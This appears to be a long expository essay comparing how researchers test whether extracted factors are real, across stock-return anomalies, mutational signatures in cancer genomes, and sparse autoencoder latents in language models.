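Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, set out why returns might fall. In the original data, a factor's average return is its true premium μ plus luck. Later, it is μ + Δμ plus new luck, which is zero on average. The expected fall is therefore

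fall = original luck − Δμ

The original luck tends to be positive because researchers select factors with high returns. Δμ is the real change in the premium, and it is negative if traders compete the premium away.

Timing helps separate luck from the effect of trading, because any return due to luck disappears as soon as the original data end, whereas most traders cannot react until they have read the paper. Chen and Zimmermann therefore treat the 26% fall in returns before publication as an upper limit for luck, since some traders may have seen early drafts. The estimate is rough because the period between the end of the data and publication averaged only about four years. Allowing for sampling error, luck could account for between 0% and 46% of the original return. Harvey and colleagues note that McLean and Pontiff dropped 12 of the 97 factors because they could not reproduce the original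 results. Counting those 12 as having lost their entire return would raise the 26% to about 35%.

The spread of the t-statistics gives a more precise estimate. If every factor were empty, t-statistics would have a standard deviation of 1. If true premiums also vary, with a standard deviation of s when measured in standard errors, the best estimate of a factor's true premium in the same units is

(1 − 1/(1 + s²)) × t

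Luck accounts for all of a published return when s = 0 and half of it when s = 1. Chen and Zimmermann find that s is about 3, so luck accounts for 10% of a published return. Other estimates are similar. *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2018), an earlier analysis of 156 factors, put the figure at 12%.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann also searched accounting data from 1963 to 1980 by computer for ratios that predicted returns. They followed the 20 strongest groups of strategies over the next four decades. Average returns did not fall between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were 40% of their original level. If the original returns had been due to luck, they would have fallen as soon as the search period ended, so the later fall must have another cause. The usual suggestions are that the internet made trading on such information easier and that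 traders learned from academic papers.

So probably most of the long-run decay is a real change in the premium and a smaller part is luck. A factor that traders have competed away was once real, but its recent returns may look just like those of a factor that was never real.

### Why two large replications disagree

Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 anomalies, which are trading strategies whose returns standard theory does not explain. Of these, 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% failed to reach 2.78. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, studied 153 factors in 93 countries and concluded that 82.4% replicate. Both teams used largely the same American data, so most of the disagreement comes from their methods.

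One difference is the treatment of very small companies. In the 2017 version, Hou and colleagues note that these make up about 60% of American stocks but only 3% of the market's value. Suppose a strategy earns 1% a month among them and nothing among other companies. It appears to earn 0.60% a month if every stock counts equally, but only 0.03% if stocks count in proportion to their value. Many original studies weighted stocks equally, while Hou and colleagues weighted them by value because tiny stocks are expensive to trade and investors could rarely have collected those returns.

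This is a good reason to doubt that a strategy would make money, but it is weak evidence that the original finding was wrong. When Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods, they reproduced nearly all the findings they checked. They also point out that the original papers had shown clearly significant returns for only about 26% of Hou and colleagues' strategies, so many of the strategies counted as failures had never been clearly shown to work. Some were variations on the original strategies, such as holding the same stocks for six months instead of one.

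Jensen and colleagues show how the replication rate changes as they alter one choice after another:

| Step | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35.0% |
| Jensen and colleagues' own data and weighting | 55.6% |
| Leaving out factors that the original studies did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Testing the return left after market exposure | 82.4% |
| Adding a standard correction for multiple testing | 75.6% |
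| Replacing that correction with a model that pools the factors | 82.4% |
| Applying the pooled model to 93 countries | 82.4% |

In a January 2021 draft, Jensen and colleagues broke down the first increase, which was then 21.9 percentage points. The largest part, 8.5 points, came from capping the weight of the very largest companies while still favouring large ones. Using more years of data added 4.3 points, and counting each characteristic once instead of once per holding period added 4.0.

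The jump to 82.4% comes from a change in what they test. Part of a factor's return may simply reflect the stock market as a whole, so they write

f = α + β × (market return) + ε

and ask whether α is above zero. Suppose a factor buys stable stocks and sells volatile ones, so that its β is −0.5. If the market earns 0.6% a month and the factor earns nothing, α is 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3%. Hou and colleagues would count this factor as a failure and Jensen and colleagues as a success. For a theory which predicts that stable stocks earn more than their risk warrants, α is the right test. An investor who only wanted to know whether the factor made money would prefer the raw return.

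The pooled model replaces the usual penalty for testing many factors. It starts by assuming that α is probably near zero, then uses data on related factors and other countries to strengthen or weaken the evidence for each factor. Suppose a factor's α is 6% a year in American data, and the model would halve it to 3% using those data alone. If another country also shows 6%, and the two records share the same true α but have independent errors, the estimate rises to 4%. If the second record duplicates the first, the estimate stays at 3%. If the other country shows 0%, the estimate for both falls to 2%.

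The usual corrections demand stronger evidence for each factor as more are tested, whereas the pooled model counts a factor's success as evidence for similar ones. That is reasonable if the factors share a cause, but if the published ones were all selected because of lucky results, the model could overstate the evidence for them. Jensen and colleagues tried to allow for this by basing the model's starting assumptions on evidence less affected by that selection, and the American replication rate fell only to between 79.8% and 81.5%.

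Returns from after a factor's original study are more persuasive evidence. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen used only these returns to test the factors that passed under their model but failed a standard correction. On average, these factors kept earning a positive α in the United States and abroad, with t-statistics above 5. The paper discloses that Kelly and Pedersen work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies.

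### Real but redundant factors

A factor that replicates everywhere can still add nothing new. Jensen and colleagues sort their 153 factors into 13 themes, such as value and momentum, and factors within a theme tend to move together. Chen and Zimmermann stress that published factors are mostly weakly correlated. Both can be true because, if the 13 themes were equal in size, only about 7% of all factor pairs would belong to the same theme.

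Chib, Xiao and Zhao (2025), in *Factors or Fake?*, asked which of the 153 factors could be explained by the others. For example, a factor that always moves half as much as a value factor earning 0.4% a month should earn 0.2%. If it does, it offers no separate premium.

Most tests start by assuming that known factors explain a new one and look for evidence against this. A factor that seems new may only be new relative to the wrong list, so Chib and colleagues instead assumed that each candidate was unexplained and looked for evidence that other factors explained it. They first combined each candidate with six well-known factors: the market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. These seven factors can be divided in 127 ways into explanatory factors and factors they explain, if at least one must be explanatory. For each candidate, the researchers added up the probabilities of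 the divisions in which the other factors explained it. They then repeated the procedure with pairs of candidates, triples and larger groups.

This process removed 126 factors. It removed 122 when it started from a different set of six that shared only the market factor with the first. Altogether, 132 factors were explained at least once, leaving 21. Those 21 include profits measured in cash, research spending relative to market value, and a stock's returns in the same calendar month six to ten years earlier.

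Chib and colleagues call the 132 factors "fake", which is misleading because they tested whether the factors were redundant, not whether they were due to chance. A Fahrenheit thermometer is redundant beside a Celsius one, but the temperature it measures is real. Their result therefore doesn't contradict that of Jensen and colleagues, who adjusted only for the market. Chib and colleagues also set a lenient standard, allowing up to a fifth of the explanations they accepted to be wrong.

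They report that portfolios of five surviving factors did much better than portfolios of five removed ones, with return-to-risk ratios of 0.86 and 0.24 in the second half of the data, from 2005 to 2024. But they chose the survivors using returns from 1995 to 2024, so this comparison is not truly out of sample.

### Useless factors

Some proposed factors are not portfolios at all. Harvey and colleagues count 40 that describe the wider economy, such as growth in consumption. Since nobody can buy consumption growth, researchers estimate its premium in two steps. They first measure each portfolio's loading β, which is how strongly its return moves with the factor. Then they compare the loadings with the portfolios' average returns:

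average return = γ₀ + γ₁β + error

If γ₁ differs reliably from zero, researchers call the factor "priced", meaning investors earn more (or less) for being exposed to it.

A useless factor is unrelated to every portfolio's return. Suppose a researcher rolls dice each month and uses the total as a factor. The true loadings are all zero, but the estimates will differ slightly from zero by chance. Small companies' stocks tend to move together, so if high rolls happen to fall in good months for small companies, all the small-company portfolios will get positive loadings. If small companies also earned more on average, the dice will appear to explain the difference in the second step.

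Longer records make the problem worse. If the dice totals are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the portfolios' monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, a typical chance loading is 5/√T, or 0.5 after 100 months and 0.25 after 400. But the gap between the average returns of small and large companies, say 0.5% a month, does not shrink. If their loadings differ by a typical chance amount, γ₁ has to rise from 1 to 2 to account for the same gap. Its usual standard error stays about the same, so the t-statistic doubles. Raymond Kan and Chu Zhang showed in 1999 that this bias arises when the model omits whatever causes the gap.

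The remedy is to check the loadings from the first step before trusting the second. Real loadings should differ from zero by more than chance would explain and should recur in another period, while loadings on the dice would fail both tests.

Kuntara Pukthuanthong, Richard Roll and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (2019) built a check of this kind into a protocol for identifying risk factors. A candidate must first be related to the common movements of stock returns, which they measure with principal components. It must then earn a premium that is a plausible reward for the risk, since a very high return for little risk suggests mispricing. The market, a profitability factor and tradable versions of some economic factors passed. Many factors built from company characteristics did not, even though several of those characteristics predicted returns.

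The protocol is useful because it tests whether a factor is a common source of risk separately from whether it predicts returns. But its first requirement can reject a real factor that affects only a few stocks, because principal components tend to miss such factors.

### Does a good theory help a factor last?

Harvey and colleagues would set a lower significance threshold for a factor that comes from a theory, because theory limits how much researchers can search the data for something that happens to fit. Many economists agree. If so, factors with a theory behind them should keep predicting returns better than ones found by brute-force search. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann tested this.

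They took 242 accounting and market variables and divided each one, and its yearly change, by each of 65 variables from the same list. Dropping redundant ratios left 29,315, most of which no economist would have thought to examine. For each of about 200 published factors, they picked out the ratios with a t-statistic beyond ±2 over the same years as the original study, usually about 6,000. They rescaled the factors and ratios to earn 1% a month in those years and compared their later returns.

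The published factors later earned 0.53% a month, and the ratios found by search earned 0.51%. The result was similar when Chen and colleagues matched each published factor only with ratios that had nearly the same t-statistic and a similar average return. It was also similar when they excluded ratios whose returns were correlated with those of the published factor.

The search even found some of the predictors that economists reported decades later. The best ratios from 1963 to 1980 included growth in a company's assets and the issue of new shares, both of which predicted lower returns.

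Whether searching works depends on the data. Chen and colleagues also formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' stock tickers, for example by buying companies whose ticker starts with A and selling those whose ticker starts with B. Some had high t-statistics, but their later returns were about zero. A t-statistic of 2 is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from accounting data than when it comes from ticker letters. The search of accounting data worked partly because people had already decided what companies should record in their accounts, so it was not free of human judgement.

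Chen and colleagues read the original papers for 199 factors and sorted the factors by the explanation given. The papers explained 117 factors as mispricing and only 36 as a reward for risk, and took no clear position on the other 46. Risk-based factors should be the most durable, but they lost about 71% of their returns, compared with 42% for the others. That difference could be due to chance because so few factors were risk-based, but the decline in the risk-based factors' own returns is statistically significant at the 0.1% level.

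More elaborate theories did no better. Mathematical models supported 25 of the factors, and the six with the most detailed models had the lowest later returns on average. One of the six concerned companies that own a lot of real estate, which in theory are riskier because they suffer more when productivity falls. The model matched many features of the American economy, but the factor earned 0.01% a month from the end of the original study's data in 2005 until 2022.

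Chen and colleagues suggest that a skilled theorist could justify almost any pattern. Alternatively, the theories may describe real risks that investors do not care about. Trading in response to publication is a less convincing explanation here than it is for mispricing. If investors learned from a paper that certain stocks were riskier, they should have demanded a higher return for holding them, which would have increased the premium.

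The comparison may still be a little unfair to published factors as a whole. Publication attracts traders, so a published factor could have started out more reliable than a searched one and then lost more of its return to competition. Of the two most famous factors, one outperformed similar searched factors after the original studies and the other underperformed them. Momentum (buying stocks that have recently risen) earned 0.66% a month, compared with 0.48% for similar searched factors. The ratio of book value to market value earned 0.62%, compared with 0.69%.

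These results are encouraging in one respect for someone with an unnamed feature, because factors that nobody had explained lasted about as well as those with a published argument. They also suggest that a plausible description adds little evidence if someone wrote it after seeing the pattern. A theory that predicted a pattern before anyone looked for it would be better evidence, but Chen and colleagues did not test such theories separately.

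## Mutational signatures in cancer

For more than a decade, cancer geneticists have extracted factors from the mutations in tumours, often without knowing what caused those factors. For some, they later found the cause and reproduced its effect in living cells in the laboratory. Finance researchers can't run a similar experiment, because they can't add a new source of risk to the stock market to see whether a factor responds.

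### Counting mutations

A tumour descends from one cell, whose DNA had been gathering mutations for years. Most of these mutations did not help the tumour grow, so they are a fairly unbiased record of whatever damaged the DNA or failed to repair it. Ultraviolet light, for example, mostly changes the base C to T where the C is next to another C or a T.

DNA has four bases, A, C, G and T, and two strands on which C pairs with G and A with T. Every change affects both strands, so geneticists name it by the C or the T of the pair. That leaves six kinds of substitution: C>A, C>G, C>T, T>A, T>C and T>G. The bases before and after the mutated one can each be any of the four, which makes 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 types. Researchers represent each tumour as a list of 96 counts, one for each type.

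Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013), in *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer*, modelled these counts as

M ≈ P × E

M has a row for each type of mutation and a column for each tumour. Each column of P is a mutational signature, a list of 96 probabilities that add up to 1. E gives each signature's exposure in each tumour, which is the number of mutations the signature contributed. The signatures correspond to loadings in factor analysis and the exposures to factor scores.

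To find P and E, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which makes the squared error ‖M − P × E‖² small while keeping every entry at zero or above. It starts from random positive numbers and updates them repeatedly. The rule for the exposures is

E ← E × (PᵀM) / (PᵀPE)

where the multiplication and division outside the brackets go entry by entry. If the current solution predicts too few of the mutations that a signature tends to produce in some tumour, the ratio is above 1 and that exposure grows. A similar rule updates P. Multiplying by a positive ratio can never make an entry negative.

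The constraint suits the data, because no process causes a negative number of mutations. It also rules out many rotations, including any that would produce a factor with negative loadings, like the one that contrasted verbal with number ability. But some ambiguity can remain. Suppose there are only three types of mutation and two processes:

| | C>A | C>T | T>C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First process | 80% | 20% | 0% |
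| Second process | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Alternative signature 1 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Alternative signature 2 | 16% | 52% | 32% |

A tumour with 500 mutations from each process has 400 C>A, 400 C>T and 200 T>C mutations, and so does a tumour with 500 from each alternative signature. If every tumour gets at least a fifth of its mutations from each process, the alternatives fit the data set perfectly. A single tumour with mutations from only the first process would rule them out, because they could match it only with a negative exposure. Tumours with very different mixtures of processes are therefore especially informative.

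### Choosing the number of signatures

The analyst has to tell NMF how many signatures to find, so Alexandrov and colleagues tried a range of numbers. For each number, they redrew every tumour's mutations at random in the observed proportions and ran NMF from a new random start, usually repeating both steps 400 to 500 times. They clustered the resulting signatures and used the silhouette width to measure how tight and well separated the clusters were. A silhouette width of 1 means that every run found the same signatures. They chose a number that gave both reproducible signatures and a low reconstruction error.

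They tried this on 100 simulated tumours built from ten invented signatures. The results were reproducible for any number of signatures from two to ten, and the error stopped falling after ten. The ten recovered signatures had an average cosine similarity, or congruence, above 0.98 with the true ones. In other simulations, signatures were hard to find if they contributed less than 5% of the mutations or if their exposures were similar in every tumour.

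This stability test cannot distinguish a real process from a systematic sequencing error. Resampling changes the counts within each tumour but not the set of tumours or how they were sequenced, so the error would be just as stable. Alexandrov and colleagues allowed for this by treating such errors as "synthetic mutational processes" that NMF would extract along with the real ones.

The results also depended on the method. *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* reported five signatures. Alexandrov and colleagues later applied their stricter procedure to the same 21 tumours and found four. Most of the missing signature seemed to have merged with a similar one.

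Even a stable signature can have several causes. About 60 chemicals in tobacco smoke can mutate DNA. Alexandrov and colleagues point out that if a group of smokers all used the same brand, these chemicals would always act together and NMF would extract one signature for all of them. One cause can also produce several signatures. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues, 2020) analysed a much larger set of 23,829 tumour samples and split the ultraviolet signature into four, possibly because light damages DNA in more than one way.

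### Disagreements between tools

The 2020 analysis used two programs based on NMF, SigProfiler and SignatureAnalyzer. Both had done well on simulated tumours, where most mistakes came from choosing the wrong number of signatures. On 2,780 real whole genomes, they disagreed most about the few tumours with extremely large numbers of mutations:

| Signatures found | SigProfiler | SignatureAnalyzer |
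|---|---|---|
| In the 94.4% of tumours with fewer mutations | 31 | 35 |
| Additional ones in the other 5.6% | 13 | 25 |

The programs also disagreed about "flat" signatures, which spread their mutations over most of the 96 types. An analyst can add a little of another signature to a flat one, or subtract a little, without making any entry negative, so the constraint does little to fix its shape. Two flat signatures, SBS5 and SBS40, are so similar that Alexandrov and colleagues could not say how much SBS40 contributes to many cancers. (SBS stands for single base substitution.)

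*Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* reports that a newer version of SigProfiler found three more signatures in the same set of genomes. So a signature that one analysis misses may still be present in the genomes.

The 2020 team concluded that extraction could not be fully automatic. They also relied on experiments, consistency across groups of tumours, and biological plausibility. Plausibility is a risky guide to undiscovered processes, as a recent colorectal cancer case suggests. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Hidden Mutational Process in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that extracted a pattern labelled SBS_D, then rebuilt it as a combination of known signatures, leaving out those considered implausible for that cancer. Although the fit was only borderline, the pattern was not counted as new.

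AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Reveal Overlooked Colorectal Cancer DNA Repair Breakdown Fingerprint* (2026) reports that Mariya Kazachkova and colleagues re-examined SBS_D and published it as a missed signature in August 2026. SBS_D resembles signatures of certain failures in DNA copying and repair, but the tumours lack the mutations that usually cause those failures, and its cause is still unknown. An analyst with enough known signatures can explain away a new one as a mixture of them, and the same could happen to an unnamed feature that someone describes as a mixture of familiar concepts.

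### A catalogue with room for unknowns

The standard reference is COSMIC, the Catalogue Of Somatic Mutations In Cancer. It identifies signatures by number, so a signature can be listed before anyone knows its cause. COSMIC added SBS89, for instance, with its cause listed as unknown. The 2020 team could suggest a plausible cause for seven of the 13 new signatures they thought were probably real.

COSMIC also keeps suspected artefacts and marks them, which should help other researchers recognise the same fault in their own data. The 2020 team extracted 67 substitution signatures and judged 49 likely to be biological. The other 18 are the ones that *Single base substitution signatures from COSMIC v3.2* lists as possible sequencing artefacts in the 2019 release. More than a quarter of the extracted signatures, then, may have come from how laboratories sequenced the DNA or how software identified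 the mutations. (Models trained on DNA in blood face a similar problem with batch effects, which are differences in how groups of samples were processed.)

The catalogue had 30 substitution signatures in 2015, 49 in 2019 and 60 by 2023. The last two counts exclude suspected artefacts. The numbering in the May 2026 release, which includes them, reaches at least COSMIC's *SBS108* (2026). COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2026) describes the collection as a high-confidence reference set that is neither exhaustive nor final.

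### Producing a signature on purpose

In 2013, Alexandrov and colleagues proposed explaining the unknown signatures by exposing cells to a suspected cause, or disabling a repair gene, and seeing whether the same pattern appeared. This worked for SBS30, whose cause was unknown when it was first identified. According to COSMIC, experiments later tied it to a failure of DNA repair due to mutations in the gene NTHL1.

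Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, did this on a large scale. They treated human stem cells with 79 known or suspected causes of cancer, usually at a dose that killed about half the cells. Each surviving cell has its own mutations, so they grew new cultures from single cells and sequenced those. Untreated cells also gain about 245 substitutions per genome in culture, so the team subtracted this background and accepted a signature only if the treated cells had clearly more mutations than the controls and a different pattern.

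Of the 79 agents, 41 left a substitution signature. The pattern from simulated sunlight had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the ultraviolet signature from tumours. For aristolochic acid, a plant toxin linked to cancers of the urinary tract, the similarity to its tumour signature was 0.99. In these two cases, the factor that NMF extracted from a mixture of processes is almost the same as the pattern that a single known cause produces.

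Researchers had linked one tumour signature, Signature 11, to the chemotherapy drug temozolomide, but the drug produced a different pattern in the stem cells. This does not refute the link, because the pattern also depends on how cells repair the damage, and stem cells may repair it differently from brain tumours.

A close match can also mislead. The chemical dibenzo[a,l]pyrene produced a pattern much like that of aristolochic acid, and it matched the same liver and kidney cancer signatures with a similarity of 0.86 or higher. Kucab and colleagues attribute this to similar damage to the DNA base adenine, and do not think the patients had been exposed to the chemical. Experiments like these show that an agent can produce a signature, but showing that it did so in a particular tumour requires other evidence. Kucab and colleagues also warn that fitting known signatures to a tumour can suggest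 exposures that never happened, which could matter in court if the agent is used in a workplace.

An experiment with gut bacteria had better controls. Some strains of *E. coli* carry a group of genes, called pks, for making colibactin, a substance that damages DNA. In *Mutational signature in colorectal cancer caused by genotoxic pks+ E. coli*, Pleguezuelos-Manzano, Puschhof and colleagues repeatedly injected such bacteria into organoids (small hollow clumps of human intestinal cells) over five months. Other organoids received the same strain with one gene disabled so it could not make active colibactin, and a third group received only dye.

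Sequencing revealed a distinct signature in the organoids exposed to colibactin but not in the other two groups. The signature came back when the researchers restored the disabled gene, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The match was weaker, at 0.77, in organoids from a second cell line. The bacteria in the main comparison differed by a single gene, so it is hard to attribute the signature to anything else about the bacteria or the injections.

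They then ran NMF on 496 colorectal cancers that had spread to other organs, without giving it the organoid signature, and it extracted a signature with a similarity of 0.95 to that one. The signature was much more common in colorectal cancers than in other types, and it also appeared in a few tumours of the urinary tract, head and neck, where *E. coli* can cause infections. Together with the experiment, this makes a strong case that colibactin left the signature in patients. It does not show that colibactin caused their cancers, and only 2.4% of the known cancer-driving mutations in colorectal tumours occurred at the kind of site that colibactin damages.

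While the study was under review, another team published SBS-A, a signature they had found in healthy colon tissue but could not explain. It closely matched the colibactin signature, so the organoid experiment had identified its cause. COSMIC now lists the signature as SBS88.

### Which early evidence proved reliable

Stability helped remove chance patterns, but it could not separate real signatures from artefacts, because the same kind of extraction also yielded the suspected artefacts.

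Recurrence also failed to exclude artefacts. According to COSMIC's *SBS48* (2025), researchers found this signature with different mutation-finding programs, at multiple sequencing centres and in additional studies. But it came from samples later blacklisted for poor sequencing quality, and COSMIC marks it as a possible artefact. Any laboratory can have poor samples, so a signature caused by poor sequencing can recur across laboratories.

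A signature can fail to recur and still be real. The 2020 team confirmed every signature in the 2015 catalogue except SBS25, which came from lymphoma cells treated with chemotherapy, and their data had no primary tumours of that type. *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures* found no SBS24 in any sample from 16 cancer types, although SBS24 has a known cause, the mould toxin aflatoxin.

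A link to a specific exposure was a better sign that a signature was real. Sunlight, tobacco chemicals and aristolochic acid all produced patterns close to the signatures already linked to them. These were easy cases, though, because doctors had known or suspected the causes for years. Even a plausible link may not be reproduced in the first cells tested, as happened with temozolomide. The same kind of evidence also exposed SBS48 as a likely artefact, because it was associated with bad samples. It therefore makes sense to compare an unexplained factor with records of how the data were collected as well as with possible causes of interest.

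There was other evidence for SBS-A before anyone knew its cause. It occurred in some people's colon tissue but not in others', and it appeared together with a pattern of small insertions and deletions, a different class of mutation. The team that found it reconstructed how the cells in each colon were related and worked out that the unknown agent had been active only in early childhood. A sequencing fault could affect both classes of mutation, but it would be unlikely to affect only mutations acquired in childhood.

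## Sparse autoencoders on language models

Geneticists could test some mutational signatures by exposing cells to the suspected cause. People who study language models can instead read the data, and they can usually tell whether a sparse autoencoder latent is active on a particular word, grammatical construction or topic. This makes language models good for checking how well the usual tests of a feature work.

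### Training the same autoencoder twice

The simplest test is to train the sparse autoencoder again from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

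They then paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once with the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the copy. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between dictionaries. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

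The threshold does not explain these low figures, because a cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose match (the two directions are 45 degrees apart) and most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated. The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on activity overlapped more than those that keep only the largest activations. In earlier studies of smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty, over 90% of latents were shared.

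In an earlier version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attributed the differences to the many local minima of the loss where training can end up. They suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than as a list of the network's true features.

Some of the unshared latents had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description could tell with 86.5% accuracy which passages activated it. Its cosine similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. The partner's description was vague and scored 56%, little better than guessing.

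### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers must also choose how many latents a dictionary has, much as psychologists choose how many factors to keep. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the error in reconstructing the model's activations. If the error fell, the latent contributed something that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

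Larger dictionaries had latents of both kinds. The smallest dictionary had 768 latents. In the dictionary with 1,536, 657 latents had no close match among those 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary reconstructed the activity noticeably worse on text where that latent was active, so it had missed some information.

Larger dictionaries merge features that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents needs two to describe a blue square. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination and needs only one at a time. The sparsity constraint favours the dictionary with nine, even though colour and shape are the simpler units.

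One way to check whether latents combine simpler features is to train a second sparse autoencoder on their directions. Trained on a dictionary of 49,152 latents, it expressed each direction as a sum of about four from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein became a mixture of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

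However, the parts left 45% of the variation in the original directions unexplained, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. "Einstein" and "German scientist" are both good descriptions, so we can't use their readability to decide which dictionary size is right.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Comparing two seeds shows only whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on activations from the middle of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, again defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

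Most latents recurred often, and the average rate was about 75%. The share of stable latents was 45% in one comparison and 52% in another, while 8% to 10% were unstable. These results are better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries. Allowing several latents to share a match made little difference.

Dictionary size does not always have the same effect, though. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2. With longer training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

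The training method matters too, as these results for the same layer of GPT-2 show:

| How the method limits activity | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 64 largest activations | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| Learns a threshold for each latent | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Penalizes the sum of activations | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

The last method gives the most reproducible dictionary but the least accurate reconstruction. Since every row uses the same network, a high share of stable features partly reflects the method and is not enough to show that a dictionary is better.

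In the main dictionary, unstable latents also tended to activate on spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often activated on phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable groups with 88% accuracy.

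Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters to GPT-2. They set a random sample of stable latents to zero, put the altered copy back into the network, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They repeated this with four times as many unstable latents, because those are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable latents). Removing the unstable latents worsened predictions much less, even though in total they would have been active about 1.6 times as often.

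In GPT-2, latents that recur across training runs also tend to matter more when removed. This is partly because training rewards directions that account for much of the model's activity. Every run is likely to find those directions, and removing them makes the reconstruction worse. The effect on GPT-2's predictions is more informative, because the sparse autoencoder was not trained to preserve those predictions.

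Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from latents pooled across seeds. After brief further training, a dictionary of the latents that recurred most often across seeds reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary of the least recurrent latents did worse than one started from random weights and trained for the same short time. But the further training made some of the recurrent latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

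### Different latents in the same space

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They took the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents and tested how well these accounted for the unstable latents of another. The directions did almost as well as the other dictionary's own, so the unstable latents occupied much the same part of activation space across seeds even though the individual latents changed.

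Sparse autoencoders have the same ambiguity as rotation in factor analysis, where different sets of factors can fit the data equally well. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, they require that activations not be negative and that only a few latents be active at once. These constraints rule out many rotations, but not all.

Suppose that part of a network's activity lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in every direction. Three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart can reproduce any point exactly, because every point is a non-negative mixture of two of them. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives new latents that reproduce every point just as well, still with at most two active at a time. But each new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the nearest old one, so by the 0.7 rule none of the three latents would count as recurring, even though both sets span the same plane.

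The same thing happened in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data. The 20 features that shared a plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the 80 that pointed in unrelated directions recurred in nearly every run. This shows how instability can arise, but they point out that it does not prove every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

The shared space in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. By the paper's measure, the unstable latents occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a space of that size. The result is good evidence that unstable latents are not pure noise, but it only slightly narrows down what they represent.

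### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights can serve as a null model for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored each latent's description by showing a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asking it to judge, from the description, whether the marks showed where the latent was active.

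The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion weights, and were further apart in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained network that received fresh random numbers as input for every occurrence of a word, so no word had a consistent representation. Scores fell almost to chance, so the describing model was not simply producing descriptions that happened to pass.

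A random network can produce readable latents because it still processes the same word similarly each time. A latent that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe correctly, but the pattern comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained networks the number grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, while in random networks most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They leave open whether sparse autoencoders find something in trained networks, but conclude that average description scores cannot show that they do.

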